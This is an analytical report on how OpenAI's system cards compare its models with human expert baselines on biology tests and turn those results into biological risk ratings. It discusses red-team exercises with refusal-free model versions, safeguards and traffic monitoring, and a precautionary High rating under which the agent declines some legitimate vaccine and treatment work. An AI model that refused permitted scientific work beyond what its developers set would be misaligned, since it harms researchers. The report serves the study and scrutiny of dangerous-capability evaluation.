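### What OpenAI disclosed about the experts

| Score | Number of experts | What OpenAI said about them | What it left out |
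|---|---|---|---|
| Planning answers | Not given | They had internet access in the GPT-4o study | Recruitment, pay, time, questions per person |
| Tacit knowledge | Not given | They had PhDs | Fields, recruitment, pay, time, internet access, questions per person, pooling rule |
| Written ProtocolQA | 19 | They had PhDs and more than a year of wet-lab experience | Fields, recruitment, pay, time, internet access, questions per person, grading, pooling rule |
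| BioLP-Bench | Not given | The score is a published average | All details of the people, who were graduate students according to Ivanov |
| Virology, one correct option | Not given | "Average human" | Expertise, recruitment, pay, time, internet access, questions per person |
| Virology, several correct options | Not given | "Domain expert" | Conditions of the test, some of which SecureBio published |
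| TroubleshootingBench | 12 | They had PhDs and were "independent" | Recruitment, pay, time, internet access, questions per person, grading, median |

Two publications from 2025 set out what a developer should report about a human baseline. STREAM is a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, and Wei and colleagues wrote a checklist for human baselines. Both appeared after OpenAI had collected its tacit-knowledge and ProtocolQA scores, so OpenAI did not break a rule that existed at the time, but the publications can still be used to judge how much a reader can learn from the cards.

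Under STREAM, a developer should describe the people in the sample and how it recruited them, give full statistics for their performance, and explain the conditions they worked under, such as time, resources and incentives. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI partly met the first requirement, partly met the second by giving a median and a consensus but no range, and did not meet the third. For the tacit knowledge test, it did not give the number of people in the sample. For TroubleshootingBench, it described how it built the questions better than how it tested the experts.

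The more detailed checklist by Wei and colleagues also covers the choice of sample size, statistical uncertainty, and whether people and models took the test under equivalent conditions. OpenAI's cards have almost nothing on these points.

The virology score, which SecureBio collected, is the best-documented expert score in the cards. But OpenAI itself had once reported more detail, publishing the number of participants, the length of the sessions, and how the markers worked for its GPT-4 study in January 2024. There may be good reasons to keep the experts' names and the dangerous questions private, but those reasons do not apply to how long people worked or what they earned.

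The expert threshold of 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 156 questions, since 56 would be 35.9% and 57 would be 36.5%. OpenAI may have calculated a value between two experts' scores, which is common for percentiles in small groups, or it may have given partial credit. The experts may also have answered only some of the questions, as 4 out of 11 and 8 out of 22 both come to 36.4%. In that case, the threshold would depend on which questions each expert was given.

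### Two changes between December and January

Both changes to the older scores first appear in the o3-mini card, eight weeks after the o1 card. OpenAI reported a ProtocolQA consensus of 57% in the o1 card in December, but 54% in the o3-mini card on 31 January (OpenAI, 2025). The description of the 19 scientists and the median of 42% stayed the same. OpenAI gave no reason for the change in the o3-mini card's biology section, and it repeated the new figure without explanation in the GPT-4.5 card a month later.

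If the group's answers covered all 108 questions and each was either right or wrong, 57% is 62 correct answers and 54% is 58, a drop of four. Stricter marking could have caused the drop and might still have left the median unchanged, because the median depends only on the scientist in the middle of the ranking. A new pooling rule is a simpler explanation, since it would change the consensus without affecting individual scores. One of the two figures could also be a misprint.

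The change did not affect any conclusion about the models. In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 scored 18% on the test, six points less than o1, so o1's score was 24%, at least 30 points below either consensus figure. Still, OpenAI was more careful when it revised a model's score. When it lowered o3's 43% on the same test in July, it told readers the old result and explained why the new one was lower.

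In December, OpenAI wrote that it had performed "new expert baselining" for ProtocolQA, which was true at the time. It repeated the phrase in the cards for o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. The group's size, qualifications and median score are all unchanged, so it is very unlikely that OpenAI tested a new group in February 2025, but someone who read only the deep research card could conclude that it had. OpenAI dropped the word "new" in April.

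The other change was to the tacit-knowledge test, where OpenAI replaced the median expert's 57% with the 80th percentile expert's 63% and kept the 80% consensus. It did not explain this change either. The new bar is more demanding, but someone reading the cards in order might think the higher score means that OpenAI had found better experts.

The new bar changed the result for one model. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI reported that every model except the released o3-mini scored above 63%. It also reported that all the models performed about equally well and that the best scored 68%, so the released o3-mini probably scored above the median expert's 57%. In that case, OpenAI could have repeated its December finding that all models beat the median expert if it had kept the old comparison.

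The two figures also show that the experts' scores varied little, if both come from the same group. Half of the experts scored above 57% and a fifth above 63%, so about 30% scored between the two. If the scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is about 7 points. On a test of 50 questions, luck alone would produce that much spread among equally skilled people. OpenAI has not said how many questions the test has. If it has only about 50, the expert at the 80th percentile may have been no more skilled than the median expert.

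### How pooled answers beat individual ones

Suppose five people answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are. Exactly three are right 34.6% of the time, exactly four 25.9%, and all five 7.8%. The majority is therefore right 68% of the time, eight points more than any member alone.

The gain is larger with four options than with two, because wrong votes can split across three answers instead of all going to one. Suppose each expert is right 57% of the time, like the median expert on the tacit-knowledge test, and that wrong votes spread evenly over the three other options, with ties broken at random. Five such experts would score about 77% as a group, and six would score about 81%. On yes-or-no questions, a group would need about 35 such experts to reach 80%.

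OpenAI's 80% consensus score could come from about six people who make unrelated mistakes, or from a much larger group whose members share the same training and tend to be wrong about the same things. A consensus score usually rises as the group grows, so it is hard to interpret without the number of people, which OpenAI has not given for this test in any of the cards.

Pooling works less well on written questions, where the median scientist was right 42% of the time. If all the questions were equally hard, the group would score about 24% when at least 10 of the 19 members had to be right, and almost 100% when one correct answer was enough. The reported scores of 57% and 54% lie between those two figures.

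Several rules could produce such scores. The group's answer might have been the most common one, which can be right even when most of the scientists are wrong, provided their wrong answers differ. Someone would then have had to decide which written answers meant the same thing. The scientists might instead have discussed each question and agreed on an answer. A strict majority rule could also give 54% if the questions varied a lot in difficulty, so that most scientists solved the easier half and few solved the rest. A discussion measures what the scientists can do as a team, whereas a vote measures how often they agree on the correct answer when working separately.

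### What 19 or 12 experts can show

OpenAI wants to compare its models with PhD scientists in general, but it tested only 19 of them, and another 19 would have had a different median. Statisticians can put limits on the true median without assuming any particular distribution of scores. If the scientists are a random sample, each has a 50% chance of scoring below the true median. The chance that four or fewer of the 19 score below it is just under 1%, and so is the chance that four or fewer score above it. The true median therefore lies between the 5th and 15th lowest scores with 98% confidence. The next narrower range, from the 6th to the 14th, gives only 94%, so at least 95% confidence requires the wider range.

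That range covers 11 of the 19 scores. OpenAI did not publish the individual scores, so readers cannot convert the ranks into percentages. If we guess that the scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the range would run from roughly 35% to 49%. Deep research, at 28%, would still be clearly below the median scientist, but o3's original score of 43% and its corrected score, whatever it was, would both be too close to the median to tell which is higher.

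The problem is worse for TroubleshootingBench, where OpenAI used the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores as its threshold. Each expert in a random sample has an 80% chance of scoring below the true 80th percentile, so the chance that all 12 do is 0.8¹², or 6.9%. Because this is more than 5%, even the highest score in the group is not a 95% upper confidence limit on the true 80th percentile. OpenAI would have needed at least 14 experts for the highest score to be one.

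With at least 95% confidence, the true 80th percentile is no lower than the sixth-best of the 12 scores, which is just above the middle of the group. So 36.4% is a reasonable single estimate, but the score that separates the top fifth of specialists from the rest could be several points lower, or higher than anyone in the group scored. The one-point difference between GPT-5 and o3 on this test is much smaller than that uncertainty.

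These calculations assume that the experts were a random sample, that they took the test independently, and that they all answered the same questions. The first is almost certainly false, however large the group, because companies usually find experts through contractors, contacts or advertisements. The people who accept may have more free time, or more interest in AI, than the average scientist.

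### Different conditions for models and people

In most of the cards, OpenAI calculated 95% confidence intervals for its models by resampling their attempts. It did not describe any intervals for the experts. Similarly, SecureBio's main results in the GPT-5 card include a standard deviation over ten runs for each model's score but none for the experts' scores. Elsewhere in that card, OpenAI did report a human score with its uncertainty, 0.22 ± 0.06 for the laboratory robot task.

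If people and models answer the same questions, some of the uncertainty in comparing them cancels out, because an unusually hard set lowers everyone's score. This helps only if each expert took the whole test. If 19 scientists divided ProtocolQA's 108 questions among themselves, a scientist given easier questions would rank higher than an equally good one given harder questions, and the median would be less reliable.

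OpenAI's intervals are also for single attempts by a model, while the expert consensus combines the answers of a whole group. On the tacit-knowledge test, nearly all the models exceeded the median and 80th-percentile scores of individual experts. They did not exceed the consensus, which is the only expert score for which the experts had help from one another.

A vote among several attempts by the model would be a fairer match for the consensus. OpenAI scored its models that way in September 2024, when the best result from a vote among 32 answers was 70.0%. In January, the best score on the same test was 68%. If OpenAI had switched to single attempts by then and the chart included the older models, voting had added only a few points to their scores. Such a small gain would not be surprising, because one model asked 32 times tends to repeat its mistakes, while scientists from different laboratories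 make different ones. A vote might therefore not have taken any of these models past 80%, but OpenAI did not report trying it with the later ones.

Web access may also have differed between the experts and the models. OpenAI blocked certain websites when it ran ProtocolQA with browsing, but it did not say whether the 19 scientists could search the web or whether the same websites were blocked for them. If they could search freely, some may have found the original protocols, and their 42% score would include help that OpenAI tried to keep from the models. If they could not search at all, the browsing models had sources that the scientists lacked. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the comparison makes the experts look too good or too bad.

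OpenAI also tried to get the best scores it could from its models. It used different prompts, supporting software and special training, and it tested GPT-5 at maximum verbosity, above the highest setting available to outside developers. It has not described any comparable effort with the experts. Good pay for correct answers, practice questions and plenty of time would probably raise a human score, while a fixed fee per question gives people a reason to hurry. The 42% may therefore be closer to how scientists perform in an ordinary sitting than to their best, whereas OpenAI meant the model scores to be near the models' best.

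Grading could also matter. The cards do not state whether the same person or program graded the written answers of models and scientists. A language model grader might give more credit to long, complete sentences than to a scientist's brief note. A difference of a few points would be enough to reverse the o3 result.

### Reasons to reuse a baseline

Despite these problems, there is a good case for using the same expert scores in every card, mainly because it makes the cards comparable. If we again assume that scientists' scores on ProtocolQA have a standard deviation of 10 points, the medians of two random groups of 19 would differ by about three points on average, and by eight or more one time in twenty. From o1 to deep research, the best model score on this test rose by only four points. If OpenAI had tested a new group for each card, a model could have overtaken the experts, or fallen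 behind them again, only because the group had changed.

Cost is another reason, though probably a smaller one. If a scientist needs ten minutes per question, 108 questions take 18 hours, and 19 scientists need 342 hours in total. At $100 an hour, that is about $34,000, close to the $37,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for SecureBio's work on groups of virologists. OpenAI can afford this, but finding 19 suitable people before every release would be harder, given that two of the cards came out two days apart.

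Secrecy also favours reuse. Every new group of experts would mean more people who had seen the unpublished tacit-knowledge questions and might discuss them.

OpenAI could have reused the scores just as often if it had tested a larger original group and published the conditions. One group of 50 scientists would have cost less than three groups of 19. OpenAI could also have added people to the original group over time, which would have narrowed the uncertainty without changing the test. Reusing a score makes its documentation more important, because any flaw in the score affects every later card that uses it.

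Reused scores can also become dated. The 19 scientists took the test in 2024 or earlier with the tools they had then, while a specialist today would often work with an AI model. The old scores are still the right comparison for asking whether a model can replace an expert's knowledge, provided that readers know the date and the tools.

### The expert scores after GPT-5

In the GPT-5.4 card of March 2026, OpenAI still used the same groups of 19 scientists for ProtocolQA and 12 experts for TroubleshootingBench. It also repeated the 22.1% expert score for virology, still labelled a median. The expert score for ProtocolQA was by then at least 15 months old.

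OpenAI no longer gave the 42% median for ProtocolQA or the 63% figure for tacit knowledge in the text. It is easy to see why it dropped the 63%, since every model had been above that for months. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI had written in August 2025 that all models scored below both the median and the consensus. In March it wrote only that all models scored below the consensus of 54%. This change would make sense if some model had passed 42%, but OpenAI did not say so in the text.

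Refusals had become a problem on the tacit-knowledge test, so OpenAI reported two scores for each model. The first was unadjusted, and the second counted as correct every refusal and every cautious answer that left out part of what the question asked for. GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking beat the 80% consensus only on the second score. For example, a model that answers 72% of the questions correctly, gets 18% wrong and refuses 10% would score 72% and 82%. If it would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others, its real ability is 72 out of 90, or 80%. The two scores are valid lower and upper limits, but when the consensus lies between them, they don't show whether the model is above or below it. In the earlier cards, OpenAI had dealt with this by testing versions that do not refuse.

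In that card, OpenAI described its models as trailing only the two consensus scores among the expert scores, and it had never explained how it pooled the answers behind them. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI said in the text that GPT-5.4 did slightly better than earlier models, but not whether any model had passed the 36.4% threshold.

By June 2026, OpenAI had largely dropped the experts from its descriptions of these tests. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a model for biological research that is available only to approved organisations. OpenAI reused ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench, the virology questions and the tacit-knowledge questions, and described most of them in the same words as before. But it left out the sentences about the 19 scientists and the 12 experts, and it mentioned no median, percentile or consensus. It discussed the new model's results mainly by comparing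 them with those of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro.

OpenAI also renamed the tacit-knowledge test "Biorisk knowledge". Since the o1 card, it had described the test's purpose in its list of tests as finding out whether models could answer as well as experts. It now describes the purpose as finding out whether they can answer questions about "biosecurity-relevant biology and laboratory knowledge", with no comparison to people, although the questions are apparently the same.

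For two new tests in that card, OpenAI set thresholds without any human score. In one, the model must pick which of five similar proteins binds to a target. OpenAI proposed 50% correct as the level for concern, reasoning that biological projects have many steps and one unreliable step can ruin them. In the other, the model designs DNA sequences and competes with Ledidi, a freely available design program. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 fell well short of the threshold, an 80% win rate. Anyone can rerun a comparison program under the same conditions, without paying experts or accounting for fatigue.

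## From expert scores to risk levels

OpenAI rated o1 Medium in biology in December 2024, and by August 2025 it was treating two models as High. Over the same period, the models' scores relative to the experts' hardly changed. The table compares the best version of each model with the expert scores on three tests. For tacit knowledge, "individual experts" means the median expert for o1 and the 80th percentile expert for the later models.

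| Model | OpenAI's decision | Tacit knowledge, individual experts | Tacit knowledge, consensus | Written ProtocolQA, median scientist | Virology, average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Medium | Above | Below | Below | Above |
| Deep research | Medium, "on the cusp" of High | Above | Below | Below | Above |
| o3 | Below High | Above | Below | Just above, later corrected to below | Above |
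| ChatGPT agent | Treated as High | Above | Below | Below | Above |
| GPT-5 | Treated as High | Above | Below | Below | Above |

### The five decisions

OpenAI rated o1 Medium because it could help experts with operational planning, and ruled out High because it could not replace the hands-on laboratory skills that novices lack. In the same card, OpenAI reported giving models some of a laboratory assistant's computer work, such as ordering DNA, and concluded that they could not yet automate it. The Safety Advisory Group, which decides the ratings, gave the released o1 the same rating as the version without refusals as a precaution.

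Less than three months later, OpenAI gave deep research the same Medium rating and repeated its sentence about helping experts. It replaced the sentence about hands-on skills with a statement that several of its biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". It did not name those tests. OpenAI expected its models to cross the High threshold soon and called for preparations such as better physical security for materials that could contribute to a threat.

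In April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group decided that o3 and o4-mini did not reach High. OpenAI repeated the "on the cusp" passage almost word for word and gave no separate reason why o3 fell short. It also published less evidence than before, with four biology tests and no exercise in which experts used or rated the model. OpenAI had given government institutes in the United States and Britain early access to run their own biological tests, but left their findings out of its biological assessment.

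ChatGPT agent was the first of these models that OpenAI treated as High, although OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It explained that earlier models had already been close to the High threshold, that the agent was a small improvement on them, and that several small improvements could together move a model past the threshold.

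OpenAI gave a different main reason for treating GPT-5's reasoning model as High. It wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" and that the decision was "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable. OpenAI also called this a precautionary approach in the card's introduction, but readiness concerns the company's preparations more than what GPT-5 could do.

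OpenAI used the phrase "on the cusp" for models it rated Medium in February, models it placed below High in April, and models it treated as High in August.

### What changed between o3 and ChatGPT agent

The expert comparisons do not explain why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent differently from o3, since the agent did not pass any expert score that o3 had fallen short of. In August, OpenAI reported that o3 was still the best model on the tacit-knowledge test, and that SecureBio had found GPT-5 broadly similar to o3. If these scores had determined the risk level, OpenAI would have treated o3 and GPT-5 alike.

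OpenAI's argument about small improvements is reasonable in principle. If a test can only detect differences of four points or more, and each new model gains two, a company that compares each model only with the last one will never find a significant change, even though the models gain ten points over five releases. Comparing every model with the same expert score is one way to avoid this problem, because the score stays fixed while the gains add up. But on the tests with fixed expert scores, OpenAI reported little or no gain from o3 to the agent, so the improvement it had in mind must have come from elsewhere.

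SecureBio's assessment is the most likely place to find support for the agent's rating, because it found the agent better than o3 at tasks that required finding and analysing several sources. According to OpenAI, SecureBio thought this gave the agent some new capabilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user. The tests with expert baselines consist mostly of single, self-contained questions, so they would largely fail to measure such a change. The rating could therefore be right even though the agent's scores had not changed. However, deep research could already search the web over many steps in February, and OpenAI had rated it Medium.

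The state of OpenAI's safeguards may also have affected the decision. A High model requires a Safeguards Report, which could delay a release if the protections aren't ready. By July, OpenAI had worked on biological safeguards for more than a year and had built a two-stage monitoring system for all of the agent's traffic. Treating the agent as High would have been easier then than treating o3 as High in April. OpenAI did not say this influenced the timing, but it cited organisational readiness as its reason for treating GPT-5 as High, which suggests that it considered more than the model's abilities.

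### Whether a score can set a rating

OpenAI does not state a rule for turning a biology score into a risk level in any of the five cards. It uses "indicators" to link test results to possible levels, but it did not publish the biological indicators or report which ones a model had met.

OpenAI was more open about cybersecurity. Deep research with browsing solved 70% of the professional-level hacking challenges when given 12 attempts at each, and OpenAI wrote that the model's results passed the indicator threshold for Medium but not the one for High. It did not give the thresholds as numbers there. In biology, the similar statement that a model "meets our medium risk threshold" refers to the model's ability to help experts, not to a score.

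In biology, the closest thing to a rule for turning expert scores into risk levels is the "indicative threshold" on TroubleshootingBench, which is the 80th percentile expert score of 36.4%. OpenAI did not explain what would happen if a model passed it. The word "indicative" suggests that passing would lead to further examination but would not determine the model's risk level.

The definitions do not include a rule for converting scores into risk levels either. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Luca Righetti quotes the first framework's definition of High as assistance that "enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a threat. This describes what happens when a person uses a model, whereas the tests score a model working alone. OpenAI did not fully write out the argument needed to get from a model's test score to its effect on what a person can do.

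### The argument for "below High"

From the tests OpenAI chose and the way it described them, the argument appears to have three premises:

1. To help a novice create a biological threat, a model must troubleshoot laboratory work as well as an expert.
2. The tests measure how well a model can do this.
3. The model scores below the experts.

If all three are true, the model cannot yet help a novice enough to reach High.

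The first premise treats expert performance as the threshold, but an adviser can be useful without reaching it. The median scientist got 58% of the written ProtocolQA questions wrong, and many of the scientists who scored no better could presumably still guide a student through an experiment. Their scores show how capable people perform on the test without establishing the lowest score at which someone's advice becomes useful.

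To see what a lower score might mean in practice, suppose a student's project runs into ten faults, and the student can ask an adviser about each one up to five times. If the answers are independent, an adviser who is right 42% of the time, like the median scientist, has about a 51% chance of getting the student past all ten faults. An adviser who is right 28% of the time, like deep research, has a 12% chance. But if the student can ask the weaker adviser about each fault up to eight times, the chance rises to 47%.

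The gap between deep research and the median scientist therefore matters a great deal over a long project, but a persistent student can make up most of it. The calculation overstates the weaker adviser's usefulness because a model that is wrong once about a fault is likely to be wrong about it again, and because the student would have to test each suggestion at the bench, which takes time and materials.

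The second premise is doubtful because the written questions already include details that a novice might miss, and nobody has to carry out the answer. The tests can still help show that a model is safe. If answering the questions is easier than coaching a real novice, a model that cannot answer them probably cannot coach a novice either.

The third premise is true of only some tests. All five models scored below the consensus on tacit knowledge, and nearly all versions scored below the median scientist on ProtocolQA. But the models scored above individual experts on tacit knowledge and above the average human on virology. To conclude that they were below High, OpenAI would have to explain why the tests they failed count for more than the ones they passed.

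A possible explanation is that if each test measures an ability a model needs to help a novice, one clear failure is enough to rule out High, however well the model does on the other tests. OpenAI did not make this argument, which would have required it to show that ProtocolQA measures a necessary ability.

### Righetti's two conditions

Righetti made the most direct objection to this kind of argument in October 2024, before OpenAI had published any of the expert baselines discussed here. He was writing about o1-preview, which OpenAI had also rated Medium because it could not replace hands-on laboratory skills. He argued on Planned Obsolescence that a test supports this conclusion only if it is clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails it.

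Righetti found that none of the three tests of laboratory ability in the o1-preview card met both conditions. The multiple-choice ProtocolQA was easy enough for a clear failure to be solid evidence, but o1-preview did about as well as the experts. The Gryphon questions on tacit knowledge might also have been suitable, but OpenAI gave no human score, so it was unclear whether 69% was a failure. o1-preview scored below the experts on Cloning Scenarios, but FutureHouse designed that test to see whether models could assist professional biologists with new research. Righetti thought a model could fail it and still be quite helpful to a novice.

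An example with invented numbers shows why the first condition matters. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can help novices, and gives it an easy test. A model that can help novices would fail the test only 5% of the time, while a model that can't would fail 60% of the time. If the model fails, the assessor's estimate should drop to about 3%.

If the test instead had little to do with helping novices, a capable model might fail it 50% of the time and an incapable one 60%. A failure would then lower the estimate only to 26%. The model fails a test in both cases, but the assessor learns almost nothing from the second failure.

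The second condition, a clear failure, matters because scores and expert baselines are both uncertain.

OpenAI's later tests address part of the objection. The finished o1's card included a human score for the Gryphon questions, but that score weakened the case for safety because every model scored above the median expert. The written version of ProtocolQA helped OpenAI's case more. Its questions supply the whole protocol and contain an obvious error, so answering them is plausibly easier than coaching a confused beginner. Deep research scored 14 points below the median scientist, a clear failure by that standard.

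OpenAI had placed o3 just above the median before correcting its score, and the same test gave much weaker support for keeping it below High. By Righetti's standard, OpenAI therefore had better evidence for keeping a model below High in February, when it began to warn that its models were on the cusp, than in April, when it decided that o3 had not reached High.

Righetti also argued that a model's score alone may not predict well what a person can do with its help. On his reading of OpenAI's charts, novices in the GPT-4o study scored 20% to 30% on long biology questions with the internet and 50% to 70% with GPT-4o. A month later, in the o1-preview card, GPT-4o alone scored close to zero on what seemed to be the same kind of question. He acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the marking in between. If it had not, a model that fails a test alone could still greatly improve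 a novice's answers, so failing even an easy test would be weak evidence of safety.

### When a model beats the experts

The opposite argument starts from the tests on which models did better than people. It holds that a willing expert could supply much of what a novice lacks. The tests measure what the expert would contribute, and the model beats the expert on them, so a novice with the model would be at least as well off as one with the expert.

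OpenAI did not accept this argument, since it left GPT-4o at Low even though that model also beat individual experts on tacit knowledge and the average human on virology.

A model that gives better written answers than an expert may still be less help to a novice. An expert helping a novice also watches the work, notices what the novice has failed to mention, and realises when their own advice isn't working. The model may do none of this, and it may make confident mistakes that an expert would catch but a novice would follow.

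A pass on an easy test can reasonably count for less than a failure, because an easy test is better at ruling a capability out than at confirming it. In the invented example, a model that can help novices passes the easy test 95% of the time, and one that can't passes 40% of the time. A pass therefore raises the assessor's estimate from 30% to about 50%, while a failure lowers it to 3%.

This would justify discounting the models' good results on virology and tacit knowledge, but not ignoring them. It also means that once models pass the easy tests, the assessor loses the best evidence of safety and has nothing to replace it. OpenAI was close to that position by mid-2025. It treated ChatGPT agent as High even though the model still scored below the median scientist on ProtocolQA, so OpenAI no longer considered that failure sufficient reassurance.

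OpenAI seems to have changed the burden of proof. Until April, it placed a model below High unless the evidence showed that the model had reached the threshold. From July, it treated a model near the threshold as High without such evidence. The same test results can support either decision, depending on whether a company would rather overestimate or underestimate a model's risk.

### OpenAI's answers

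The cards contain three answers to these objections, although OpenAI did not address them to Righetti or any other critic.

OpenAI repeatedly described its results as a lower bound. This is a good reason for caution, but it undermines the argument for "below High", which depends on the model being unable to do what it failed to do in the test. Righetti gave an example from cybersecurity. Several months after GPT-4 Turbo's release, a team at Google combined it with specialised tools, and its score on a set of attack tasks rose from 5–25% to 75–100%.

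A company can try to allow for such gains. Righetti noted that Anthropic had estimated a 30% chance that Claude 3 would cross one of its warning thresholds within three months as techniques improved. He found no similar forecast in OpenAI's card for o1-preview. Such a forecast would give "on the cusp" a more definite meaning, since readers could later check whether it was right.

OpenAI also explained that its test results are only indicators, and that the Safety Advisory Group judges the evidence as a whole. This is sensible, because no single test captures a model's ability to help a novice, and a fixed rule would have given strange results. Rating every model that beat the average human on virology as High would have included GPT-4o, while requiring a model to beat the median scientist on ProtocolQA would have excluded ChatGPT agent. But outsiders can't check the group's judgement, because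 OpenAI published neither the biological thresholds it used nor its reasons for weighing one test above another.

The third answer is that hands-on skill remains a barrier however well a model scores. OpenAI gave this reason for ruling out High for o1, and it is partly convincing, since a person can't learn to handle living samples from text alone. But if hands-on skill were an absolute barrier, no score on a written test could bring a model close to High. Yet OpenAI concluded from several of its biology tests that its models were on the cusp of High, and all six biology tests whose results it published for deep research used written answers or multiple choice.

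OpenAI must therefore have come to believe that good advice can make up for some missing skill, or that more novices could acquire the skill than it had assumed. It did not explain the change or publish a measurement of either effect. When it released o1-preview, it was developing a full laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, but the biological assessments for the five models contain no results from such a study.

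### What the experts thought of the models

OpenAI also had specialists use some of the models and rate the risk. These ratings address danger more directly than test scores do, but they depend on the specialists' judgement.

For o1, experts from Signature Science, an organisation that does national security work in the life sciences, designed scenarios in which someone tries to create a new chemical or biological threat. They worked through 34 of them with a version of o1 that had no refusals, and rated the results against OpenAI's risk levels, 22 as Medium and 12 as Low. OpenAI reported that the model was good at drawing together published research, but that the experts found no significant improvement over existing resources in designing threats that were both new and feasible.

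OpenAI repeated the exercise with deep research, using 31 scenarios, and rated none of them High or Critical. Its experts thought deep research was a step beyond o1 because it could connect separate areas of biology and apply them in new ways. But OpenAI wrote that deep research still could not give answers the experts considered both novel and technically feasible.

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI reported only that Signature Science rated no scenario Critical. For the two earlier models, it had also given the number of scenarios and said whether any were High. Perhaps OpenAI now regarded new designs as a test for the Critical level only, but whether any scenario was rated High is the detail most relevant to deciding if the model reached that level.

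Even a complete set of ratings from this exercise would provide little evidence about novices. The experts wrote the scenarios, asked the questions and sought help with new threats. The High level concerns people without such training, and even in the ChatGPT agent card OpenAI described its threshold in terms of helping novices with known threats. The number of scenarios is also small. If the 31 used for deep research were a random sample of similar scenarios, finding no High ratings would be consistent with a true rate of such ratings of up to about 9%.

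Ratings also depend on who gives them. In the separate o1 exercise on nuclear and radiological weapons, specialists first rated four of 42 conversations High, but further reviewers lowered all four to Medium or Low. OpenAI did not describe a similar second review of Signature Science's ratings.

OpenAI asked a different group of experts about novices when it assessed deep research. After seeing the test results and using the model for a limited time, they concluded that the average novice "would not be fully enabled" to create a biological threat. That conclusion addresses the first framework's definition of High, which required a model to enable people with basic training. But the same card described High as being able to "meaningfully help" a novice, and the experts' conclusion doesn't rule that out, since a person can receive meaningful help and still fail.

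The seven experts who reviewed ChatGPT agent came closer to addressing that question. They tried biological tasks with a version that did not refuse requests, then completed a survey about how well it did and how much it would help people with different levels of training. Some tasks involved retrieving protocols, troubleshooting and answering specialist questions, while others required the agent to act on the user's behalf, such as by operating biological design software.

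The seven experts rated the agent about as highly as a subject-matter expert on the first kind of task. They rated it lower on the second, where it gave incomplete answers and had technical problems. OpenAI called their average rating of about 7.7 out of 10 a "success rate", but it doesn't measure the share of tasks completed.

They thought the agent would be most useful to graduate students and to researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience and judgement. It might reduce days of research to minutes for these people. OpenAI's definitions do not cover this group well, because Medium covers help for experts and High covers help for novices. Someone with two years of laboratory work is neither an expert nor a novice, and might gain more from a model than either would.

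The experts were more doubtful about beginners. They thought an undergraduate with some knowledge of biology would still need practical skill and critical judgement, because the agent gave wrong details that could set back even a partly experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. They thought the real threat would be a resourceful, persistent novice.

This is a more moderate version of OpenAI's argument about o1. A lack of hands-on skill and good judgement slows a novice down, but may not stop one who has enough time and money. The delay also makes monitoring more useful. OpenAI's analysis for the agent concluded that a person would have to keep using a model for weeks or months to cause harm, which would give the company many chances to notice.

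The review still relied on specialists' estimates of how well other people would do. No novice took part, and the published results include no comparison with people who did the same tasks without the agent. Experts can overestimate beginners because they forget how much they know, or underestimate them because they assume everyone must learn the way they did.

### High as a precaution

In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran praised OpenAI for classifying the agent as High "even without definitive evidence of risk", and called such caution essential for new technologies. Teran is a consultant to the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks.

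When the tests can't distinguish well between harmless and dangerous models, it makes sense for OpenAI to treat a model as High. If the model is actually harmless, OpenAI will spend money on unnecessary safeguards and refuse some legitimate requests, but people could die if it treats a dangerous model as Medium.

Too much caution is the less harmful mistake, but it still hinders scientists. OpenAI trained the agent never to give detailed, practical help with a broad category of high-risk biology, which includes some work on vaccines and other treatments. It was building a programme to give approved researchers a less restricted version. Teran asked how OpenAI would vet those researchers, how well its safeguards would resist attempts to get around them, and how quickly it would detect misuse. Her approval therefore depended partly on how the safeguards performed.

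Rating models High as a precaution also makes the rating less informative. Before July 2025, a High rating would have meant that OpenAI believed a model could meaningfully help novices. For ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, it meant that OpenAI could not rule this out, or wanted to be ready for a model that could help them. If OpenAI later finds definitive evidence that a model has crossed the threshold, the rating will stay the same, and readers will learn of the change only from the accompanying text.

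## Trials with novices and experts outside the cards

OpenAI's definition of High concerns what a novice can do with a model's help. Researchers can test this directly by giving some novices a model and others only the internet. Two groups published such experiments in February 2026, one done in a laboratory and the other on computers. A third group compared AI agents with biologists on practical computer tasks and documented its human scores more fully than OpenAI had.

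### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory trial, which ran from June to August 2025. Luca Righetti, who had criticised OpenAI's reasoning about o1-preview, was one of the senior authors. The team recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. A statistician then randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone. The other 77 could also use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3 from the start and GPT-5 for about the last two weeks.

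Participants worked in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. Staff told them the goal of each task but gave no protocol, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could not ask anyone for help. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

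The team's main measure, fixed in advance, was completing three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (joining pieces of DNA into a planned sequence) and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Some of the percentages below are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

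| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
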